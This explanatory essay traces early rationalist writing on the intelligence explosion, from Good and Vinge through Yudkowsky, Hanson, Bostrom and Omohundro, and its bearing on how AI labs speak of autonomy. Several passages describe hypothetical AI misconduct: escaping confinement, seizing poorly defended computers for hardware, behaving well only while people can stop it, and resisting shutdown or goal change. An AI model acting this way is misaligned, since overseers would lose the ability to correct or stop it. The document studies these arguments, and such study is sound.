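# Early rationalist writing on the intelligence explosion and its influence on how AI labs describe autonomy

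## What is an intelligence explosion, and who are the rationalists?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines helping to design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good described one in 1965. From about 2000, a small online community took up the idea and argued that a machine able to improve itself could quickly outgrow human control. Its members gathered first on mailing lists and later on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. They are called rationalists because they also wrote a lot about how to reason well. Some of their vocabulary now appears in documents from AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

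### Good's argument

Good needed only a few sentences to make his case in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". As premises and conclusion it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
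4. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good left the reason for the last step implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers explained it in *The Singularity* (2010). If people built the first such machine, and it designs machines better than people do, then it can design one better than itself. The next machine can do the same, and so on.

The argument depends on the second premise, that designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which the machine surpasses people. A machine that beat everyone at chess, law and surgery but could not design machines would change a great deal, yet it would remain only as capable as its makers left it. If it can also design machines, each improvement can help produce the next.

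People disagree about how much design ability each gain in intelligence adds. Good's argument assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He judged it the most crucial assumption in the argument and saw several ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on. A steady gain of 10 per cent would produce an explosion, multiplying the starting level by about 117 after fifty generations. If the gains halve each time, the systems still improve themselves but never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting level.

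Chalmers also found that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It needs some ability that amplifies itself. His example is programming, since a better programmer can write a better programming system. Other abilities, such as scientific research or weapons design, then increase rapidly only to the extent that they improve along with the self-amplifying ability.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, both quote the passage without this condition, so a reader who knows Good only through either of them sees just the promise. But the worry about control is as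 old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing as expecting, in 1951, that machines would at some stage take control.

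### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) popularized "the Singularity" as a name for the event, a term he had first used ten years earlier. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

His larger change was to drop Good's hope that the machine would be docile. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought confinement was impractical. He argued that a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would surely, over some years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He didn't expect governments to stop the work either, because every advance in automation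 brings a competitive advantage, and a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

Vinge based his predicted date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He acknowledged that the event might never happen if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, and that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would follow a runaway.

### From the extropians to the Singularity Institute

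The people who took these ideas furthest met online. Many were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's mailing list became a meeting place for people with futuristic interests. In his history, Bostrom counts the economist Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars. *A Double Feature on the Extropians* lists Bostrom as a prominent member, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the central figure among the rationalists. As late as 2005, Bostrom found transhumanists divided over the Singularity, with some thinking it more likely that progress in AI would never bring very sudden change.

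Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. Chalmers quotes its argument that if computing speed doubles every two years of work, and AIs do the work, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped defending its date, 2021, and its reliance on hardware trends. In February 2000 he started a mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes it as a split from the extropians' list for people who wanted to talk coherently about the most shocking ideas. The biggest of those was artificial general intelligence, a machine as versatile as a person.

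Yudkowsky is now well known for warning about such machines, but in 2000 he wanted to build one quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he posted to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000, explained how. The plan depended on a *seed AI*, a program that its makers understand, that is much smaller than the mind it should grow into, and that can rewrite and improve itself. It would start out less able than a person, redesign itself, use the gain to redesign itself again, and continue past human ability. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave the reasoning behind this, which is that once an artificial mind has any intelligence, however primitive, that intelligence becomes a tool for building the rest.

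He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, the construction of things molecule by molecule, which he thought was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he saw AI as the way to prevent that. The plan called for open-source software, an industry to grow around it, rich supporters in Silicon Valley and a nonprofit institute to coordinate the effort. It also advised supporters to be ready to fight regulation of AI, and to evade it if they lost.

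Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its official purpose from 2000 to 2006, as listed in its tax filings, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people. By September 2000 he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, though the aim had not changed. He now thought a private team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources.

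The turn from building to warning was gradual. Timelines dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, would not necessarily follow human morality to 2000–2003. The Singularity Institute's filings for 2007 still describe developing a self-modifying AI, though now a "safe, stable" one. From 2010 they describe developing the theory of such a machine and improving humanity's chances of survival. The Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, and describes the Institute as the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Even then, the last clause of the filing allowed MIRI to build such an intelligence itself "as necessary". Both the early plan to build and the later warnings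 rested on the premise that the first machine to improve itself past human ability would settle what happened to everyone else.

By then, the Singularity Institute saw the danger as an AI that was indifferent to people and could take the scarce resources they need to survive. It dismissed the idea of resentful robots rebelling as science fiction. A broader thesis, now called *instrumental convergence*, is that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to survive, gain resources and resist changes to its goals.

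### The blogs and the Oxford institute

The interest in rationality grew out of the AI project. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky despaired of how people on SL4 reasoned, withdrew to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and then decided to teach the thinking skills he believed the research required. He began in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he and Hanson were the main contributors. In February 2009 his posts there became the initial material for LessWrong, a community site, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. By 2011 the Singularity Institute was claiming over 100,000 unique visitors a month for LessWrong and calling the rationality community a critical source of funding and talent. People who came to learn about bias or probability were therefore reading a site that also recruited for work on the intelligence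 explosion.

Overcoming Bias came partly out of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in Oxford in 2005 to study the largest questions about the human future. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, counts the blog among the institute's early outreach in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Sandberg and Bostrom had both been Extropians. Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. A year later Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute closed in April 2024.

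Work at Oxford gave the argument academic standing that a mailing list could not, but it was not a wholly independent check because several of the same people had been discussing these ideas together since the 1990s.

### The terms

*Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, is improvement that also raises the ability to make further improvements. For example, making a program faster is recursive if the program then uses its extra speed to find the next gain. Labs now use the term for AI that designs and trains its successor, which need not involve a program rewriting its own code. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the term to Yudkowsky's 2001 writing but uses it much more broadly, including for cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that broad sense, RSI can happen without leading to an intelligence explosion.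 *Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the engineering and experiments that produce better AI.

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft one lasts years or decades. *Foom* is slang for a hard takeoff driven by self-improvement. The AI-Foom debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky held on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, is named after it. Good's argument does not imply a particular speed. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a day or two after the event. Chalmers allowed decades for each step beyond human level.

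*Autonomy* is the most confusing of these terms because it has two senses. It can mean working for long periods without supervision, like a house-sitter who looks after a home for a month without needing to phone the owner. It can also mean acting outside what people have authorised, like a house-sitter who rents out the spare room without permission on the first day. Long unsupervised work gives more opportunity for overstepping, but someone can do either without the other.

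The same holds for machines. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A longer horizon is evidence that the model can sustain work, but does not by itself show whether it will follow its instructions. *Autonomous replication* means that an AI system copies itself to computers its developer does not control and keeps itself running there. It counts as overstepping when nobody has authorised it. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

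### The question

Ord observes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about using AI to do more and more of the work of building its successor. This plainly resembles Good's argument, and Ord himself begins from Good's definition. But the resemblance could have several explanations. A lab may be repeating the old argument, which rests on an untested premise about design ability. It may have revised the argument, keeping the feedback loop but changing the kind of machine, the speed or the share of the work left to people. Or it may have separate grounds, such as measurements that would be equally strong evidence without the early discussions on SL4. Which of these is true of the labs' current claims about AI that builds AI, and about AI that oversteps its instructions?

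## How was the explosion supposed to happen, and why did Hanson doubt it?

Good's argument depends on a machine that designs machines better than people do, but Good never described how it would design them. Yudkowsky gave a much more detailed account in two posts on Overcoming Bias, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", published on 1 and 2 December 2008. The posts were part of a long exchange with Robin Hanson that MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to a web page by Dai and Crowley that is also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

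Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local jump in ability, one that would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades and happen inside a single AI. That AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He noted that most critics disputed the speed. Hanson mainly disputed that one machine could do it alone.

### Closing the loop

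Yudkowsky sorted the work behind any invention into layers. An engineer designs a bridge using knowledge of gravity, which people gained through science. They invented science with their brains, which evolved by natural selection. Throughout human history, influence ran almost entirely from the deeper layers to the ones built on them. Knowledge made it easier to find more knowledge, and farming fed more people to look for it, but nobody could use either to redesign the brain. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, still thought with the same neurons afterward.

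An AI could improve the methods it runs on. When it writes a chess program, it does roughly what a human programmer would do. Writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories is also a programming problem, but the AI itself runs on such a method. If it finds a better one, it can install it and then tackle the next problem, including the next improvement, with a better memory.

In 2008 Yudkowsky reserved the term recursive self-improvement for this step. He was impatient with people who said humanity was already improving itself in the same way, since inventing science does not rewire anybody's brain. One reader of "Hard Takeoff" raised a different difficulty, suggesting that the code of a working AI might be short and already well tuned, while its mind consisted of a huge set of learned numbers that even the AI could not easily rework. Such an AI might still build a better successor,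 but it could not improve itself by editing its own program.

To predict what would happen once the loop closes, Yudkowsky reasoned from the two layers that have left a record. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains for hundreds of millions of years, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. Human brains, which hardly changed over the last ten thousand years, then worked on knowledge and technology, which grew exponentially or a little faster. He saw no sign that better brains had become harder for evolution to find. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

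This evidence covers only blind search up to the human level, so it doesn't show what an intelligent designer would encounter beyond that. Yudkowsky mostly answered that it would be suspiciously convenient for diminishing returns to set in at just that point.

### Stall or run away

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of a closed loop with a bond that pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, you have received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If you buy more bonds with it instead, the total grows by compound interest.

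Yudkowsky did not think every closed loop takes off. A programmer can run an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. The compiler may come out 50 per cent faster, but the extra speed does not help it find further improvements, so the gain comes once. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of improvement and then stalled. Yudkowsky argued that a more capable system would find improvements large enough to lead to others, and its growth would become runaway. He thought anything in between very unlikely, because the gains would have to shrink at precisely the rate that kept progress at a human pace, a target he called the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

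Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving simple equations. But simple equations are enough to check whether "stall or run away" follows from closing the loop. Let y be the ability of a machine and t the time in years. If outsiders of fixed ability do the improving, y rises by the same amount every year:

dy/dt = m

If the machine does the improving, and doubling its ability doubles the rate of improvement, then

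dy/dt = m·y

This is the reinvested bond. More generally,

dy/dt = m·y^k

where the exponent k measures how strongly ability feeds back into improvement. Setting k = 0 gives the first equation and k = 1 the second. For any other k the solution, starting from y = 1, is y = [1 + (1 − k)·m·t]^(1/(1 − k)). With m = 0.1 it gives these values:

| Feedback | y at t = 10 | y at t = 50 | y at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
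| k = 0 (constant growth) | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| k = 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| k = 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 1,024 |
| k = 1 (exponential) | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| k = 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | infinite |
| k = 2 | infinite | – | – |

The runaway part of Yudkowsky's claim holds here. If k is even slightly above 1, ability passes every finite level by time t = 1/(m·(k − 1)). With k = 2, the machine is only ten times as able as at the start when t = 9, but a hundred times as able when t = 9.9. Steady exponential growth requires k to be exactly 1, which would be a coincidence if k could take any value.

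But none of the cases in the table stalls. Even with k = 0.5, the machine improves forever and its yearly gains keep growing. Growth stalls only if the equation includes something else, such as a ceiling. Ord models one by subtracting a term that starts small and grows, which gives dy/dt = m·y − m·y²/K, where K is the highest level the machine can reach. With K = 1.5, to match the compiler's one-time gain of 50 per cent, ability is 1.27 at t = 10 and almost at its limit by t = 50. With K = 1,000, ability at t = 10 is 2.71, against 2.72 with no ceiling, so an observer could not tell from the first ten years whether that ceiling existed.

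The equations also don't determine the speed. A reader commented under "Hard Takeoff" that the post contained a false dichotomy, because m can take any value and no line separates fast from slow. Mathematically, that is right. With k = 1 and m = 0.1, the machine doubles its ability about every seven years. With m = 10 it does so every 25 days, and with m = 0.001 it takes almost seven centuries. A runaway can also start very slowly. With k = 2 and m = 0.001, ability goes to infinity after a thousand years but has only doubled after five hundred. A loop that never runs away can still outpace people, since k = 0.5 with m = 10 multiplies ability by 36 in the first year.

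So "stall or run away" has to be a claim about the loop's speed relative to people, and Yudkowsky defended it that way in the comments. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold to live in, and people think of mild temperatures as normal only because they live in one of the rare mild places. In the same way, he argued, most possible rates of self-improvement would look to us like either standing still or an explosion. This argument treats the rate as a random draw, which it isn't quite. As another reader noted, people do all the early work on the AI and supply its parts for some time afterwards, so the loop starts at a human pace. How long it stays there depends on how soon the AI can take over the slow steps, and we can't work that out from a general argument about closed loops.

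Yudkowsky's critics also asked why an AI should follow such an equation. In the comments on a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he explained that "adding a recursion" means replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). A critic replied that it is an open question which AIs would do that.

### Other reasons to expect a jump

"Hard Takeoff" is mostly about sudden gains that could set off the feedback loop without depending on it. One such gain is in hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over badly defended computers on the internet, or rents more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on the larger machine. He compared this to a pile of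 uranium, where adding more uranium can make the reaction self-sustaining. He also contrasted brains in the human lineage, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that might spread to five thousand times the hardware in five minutes.

A related guess was that high-quality thought at computer speed could arrive almost at once if researchers already had fast computers when they discovered how to make them think. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second.

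Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean knowledge about the structure of a problem that lets you solve it without searching through it. Calculus, for example, makes many physics problems easier. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, searched through enormous numbers of positions, whereas Garry Kasparov relied on regularities in the game. Yudkowsky thought this explained why computers needed exponentially more computing power for each step up in chess, while people seemed to improve in proportion to their study. An AI that acquired insight into its own design could keep improving without needing exponentially more computing power for each step.

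He thought the most important threshold was the point at which an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, as well as its own code. Until then, the programmers would do most of the work of improving it. After that, the AI could take over the whole chain of work that had produced it, and he expected "the real FOOM" to happen then. This part of the 2008 account is the closest to what labs now mean by RSI.

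Yudkowsky saw so many possible jumps and bottlenecks that he gave up on predicting the course in numbers. A reader objected that he then could not rule out a six-month takeoff. He did name some things that should not happen if he was right. An AI should not improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. If an AI mostly didn't modify itself, programmers should not be able to raise it smoothly to human level and somewhat beyond without setting off an explosion. He allowed that they might get it to average human ability that way, but he would have counted this partly against his view.

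### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the exchange in November 2008 with an imaginary company. Tools help to make other tools, and sometimes they do so in a circle, where A improves B, B improves C and C improves A. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, they all improve quickly for a while, but such bursts usually fade. By Hanson's count, at most three in human history were large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

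Hanson imagined a firm named UberTool asking a venture capitalist to fund a set of tools that are unusually good at improving each other. The firm would sell a few minor patents but keep its main inventions to make its own toolmakers more productive. It would reveal itself only when its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

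The engineer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. He saw earlier than almost anyone that computers were especially suited to this, and he led a skilled team that worked on it for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools had not made its members radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

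Engelbart's work was a good test of UberTool's plan, because he had picked the most powerful invention of the century and was largely right about what people would do with it. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. A tool needs a few key insights, but it also needs "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community", which a small team cannot produce alone, however good its central idea. Hanson asked why, if nobody would believe in UberTool, anyone should believe in a small team of AIs, or a single AI, that does the same thing.

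Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. Better software might make a writer seem 20 per cent more productive, but most of the work of writing happens in parts of the brain that software cannot improve, so the ability that matters, coming up with the next good idea, may improve by only 2 per cent. Engelbart's team also depended on other people's progress. If a group produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by only half a per cent. If a 50 per cent improvement leads to one of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent, the total gain is about 67 per cent, which is not enough to beat a world with a thousand times as many brains. But Yudkowsky thought "it would be a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind and could automate more and more of the work that the outside world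 does.

Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore agree about Engelbart but disagree about whether an AI would escape his problem. Hanson had one well-chosen case, in which the people stayed the same while their tools improved. Yudkowsky could explain that case, but he had no example of a loop that had closed in his sense and then led to rapid improvement, and the two programs he named had both stalled.

Hanson also objected more broadly to Yudkowsky's method. Yudkowsky had built a theory in which the greatest accelerations come from changes to whatever does the improving. Hanson took this to imply that writing and science should have sped up human history more than anything else since human culture began. Yet the big changes in growth came with farming and industry, and few early farmers could write. He added that an AI able to change its own design would not necessarily have the wisdom to make useful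 changes. Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to explain how fast useful information accumulates, and that population and output are poor measures of this. Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky had other data, because it was hard to see where his confidence came from.

Hanson wanted people to test new theories on familiar things before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before it existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do so. This limits his rule, but it does not make an untested theory more likely to be true.

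In a 2010 post, Hanson restated his view with a joke about cities. Land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of who and what was already there. Someone who discovered a deep theory of cities could build a better one on empty land, make trillions and use the money to design even better cities. Nobody worries about this "city-ularity", because no single theory supplies the many details people must get right for a city to work well, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

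### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson accepted that machines could speed up growth enormously. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites him as predicting a world economy that doubles every month to every year. But he doubted that a single project would be responsible for it. He thought a leader pulls far ahead when success depends on a few crucial choices and rivals cannot see what it is doing. Many small choices, leaky information, shared standards and suppliers who gain from the leader's success all keep competitors close together. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, but the advantages of farming and industry spread much more widely. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information having become leakier.

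Yudkowsky described the future he thought Hanson expected, but warned that he might have it wrong. In this future, many specialised AIs, each better than people at some things, trade skills with one another and with human firms. Together they grow very fast, though none could do so alone. Yudkowsky found this implausible because human abilities share so much machinery. He thought an AI that could do biological research like a person would need most of what it takes to learn other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could trade what they had learned. In 2008 nobody could buy a standard package of knowledge and plug it into a new AI system.

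Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that the outcome depends on how much a project can do for itself. Engelbart, for example, relied on other companies for chips and electricity. Yudkowsky thought an AI might avoid this dependence by using nanotechnology, starting with custom proteins ordered by mail from a laboratory. Hanson doubted that a handful of proteins would be enough to defeat everyone else. When Yudkowsky asked why, Hanson replied that he was only pointing out how much intelligence this assumed. A week-old machine would have to know enough to build, from those proteins, an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. The local version of the explosion therefore also depended on an assumption about manufacturing, which a better argument about software would not remove.

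*Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, uses Google to show how large the gap is for an ordinary company. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working time searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its time, so it makes its next improvement only very slightly sooner. To get anything like a chain reaction, Google would have to supply most of what its own employees need.

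The dispute matters for more than the winner's profits, because if one machine pulls away from everyone else, its goals could largely determine what happens next (why those goals might be bad for people is a separate argument). Events may still move too fast for people if many machines and firms speed up together, but rivals and trading partners can then limit what each one does.

### How large is each gain, and how long does it take?

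Later writers tried to make the argument more exact. Chalmers's proportionality thesis covers the gains from one generation to the next but not how long a generation takes, so it is compatible with very different rates of progress. If each machine is 10 per cent better than the last and takes a year to build, fifty generations take fifty years. If the first generation still takes a year but each 10 per cent improvement also makes a machine 10 per cent faster at building its successor, each generation takes 1/1.1 as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into eleven years.

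In his 2013 paper Yudkowsky called the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment: how much further improvement an AI gets by putting its improvements back into improving itself. He compared it to the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor gives rise to. (He wrote this number as k, but it is not the exponent k in the table.) Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. He set out three positions:

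- In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain costs exponentially more work. If 100 units of work produce a return equal to the natural logarithm of 100, that is 4.61. Add the return to the work and try again, and it rises to 4.65, where it stays.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AIs speed up growth gradually as part of the world economy, and no single one matters much. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson.
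- In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI to get a lasting return quickly buys, steals or writes its way to far greater ability.

He still defended the explosion, but he now presented the size of the return as an open problem and asked each side to state its assumptions precisely enough for historical evidence to rule some of them out. This was a more modest claim than in 2008, when he had come close to saying that history already excluded a soft takeoff.

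Bostrom put the same question as a ratio in *Superintelligence*. The rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). After the point he called the "crossover," most of the effort comes from the system itself. Effort then rises with ability, so the ratio turns into the equations above. If recalcitrance stays constant, k is 1. If it grows with the square root of ability, k is 0.5, and if it halves whenever ability doubles, k is 2.

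Bostrom expected the effort put into improving AI to rise as it approached human level, first because people would invest more and then because the AI would contribute. He thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the AI more intelligent, might well fall, since a machine could buy more hardware or read everything on the internet. He concluded that a takeoff lasting minutes to days, or months to years, was more likely than one lasting decades.

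The ratio is true by definition, so the argument depends on the two estimates. As *Superintelligence 6* lays out the argument, its weakest step is the claim that rapid progress before crossover will either be explosive in itself or bring crossover close. The guide's writer did not think the argument held. For example, government funding for renewable energy rose sharply around 1980, but a quick look at several measures of progress showed surprisingly little response. One participant in the group asked why an AI that could read at great speed would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of web text long before anyone could call the models human-level, so that text would not be a new resource for a human-level AI.

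How long each round of improvement takes can matter more than how much it adds. Yudkowsky's reactor analogy shows this better than his three scenarios do. When Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

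Ord centres his analysis on this delay, which he calls the generation time. The equations in the table assume that every gain feeds back instantly. If the machine with k = 2 instead improves itself once a year, its ability at t = 10 is 6.1 rather than infinite. The delay hardly makes the machine safe, since its ability is past 16,000 five years later. But its ability never reaches infinity unless the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited time. Ord thinks that is very unlikely, because the rounds range from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for a new generation of chipmaking machinery. He finds it more plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential when the rounds could get no shorter, and level off later.

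Ord also points to a problem with measuring k at all, because its value depends on the scale. Each time a chess player's odds of beating a given opponent multiply by a fixed factor, the player's rating rises by about the same number of points. A program whose rating climbs steadily is therefore improving at a constant rate in points (k = 0) but exponentially in odds (k = 1).

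## Why was a self-improving machine expected to escape control?

The equations for self-improvement describe how fast a machine's ability might grow. They leave open what the machine would do with it. A machine could become superhuman in an afternoon and go on following instructions, and Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 relied on the first such machine helping people. To get from an intelligence explosion to loss of control, the early writers needed a second argument:

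1. A machine can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, including one that is worthless or harmful to people.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to survive, to gain resources and to stop anyone changing the goal.
3. A capable machine with such reasons would behave well for as long as people could still stop it.
4. If its ability then grows fast enough, it gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it.

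Only the last step of the argument relies on explosive growth. Thorstad (2024) draws much the same distinction in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where rapid growth accounts for the machine's power and other premises account for its motives. Explosive growth with good goals would produce the utopia that Good hoped for. If the goals are bad but growth is slow, people have time to notice and rivals have time to catch up.

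### Any goal, any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the first premise the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as perpendicular axes of a graph. Almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent, including a machine of superhuman intelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

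Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he can plan as well as anyone. Bostrom argued that a machine might likewise plan superbly but lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths, even if such truths exist and anyone who fully grasps them acts on them.

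Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, has some sympathy for the opposing view that a more intelligent being is more likely to discover moral truths and act on them. But the escape argument requires only that builders could give a very capable machine a bad goal by mistake, not that the full thesis is true.

Bostrom was writing partly against the habit of assuming that other minds work like human ones. He quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed that a giant insect would too. People make the same mistake when they expect a clever machine to be wise and kind, or to be resentful.

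The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible, not how likely a bad one is. Bostrom separately claimed that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human values. A bad outcome looks likely mainly because of this second claim, and he gave little argument for it.

### Reasons that almost every goal supplies

At a conference in March 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro explained why even a harmless goal could be dangerous (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). His example was a robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal of playing chess. He thought it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody programs it to fear death. It also has a reason to acquire more time, energy and computing hardware,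 which would help it play. If someone changed its goal to checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its goal too.

Real programs don't pursue goals consistently, so Omohundro had to explain why a self-improving one would. He relied on a theorem from economics: an agent can avoid exploitation only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some consistent measure of how good outcomes are. A driver who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will go in circles, using up fuel without ending up anywhere better. Competition removes only the inconsistencies that competitors are exploiting, but a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all of them. Omohundro therefore expected self-improvement to turn almost any AI into a consistent maximiser.

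Bostrom was less sure about that step. He argued that an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and it saves the effort of fixing them. He also disliked Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", because we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file a tax return, even though most have a reason to file one whatever else they want.

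Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, adds better technology and greater intelligence to the list of things that help with most goals, and ranks survival below protecting the goal. Software can copy itself, so it may not matter to an AI whether a particular copy keeps running, as long as something with the same goal does. Bostrom and Omohundro both allowed exceptions in which an agent might change its goals. For example, an agent that nobody trusts might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to deal with it.

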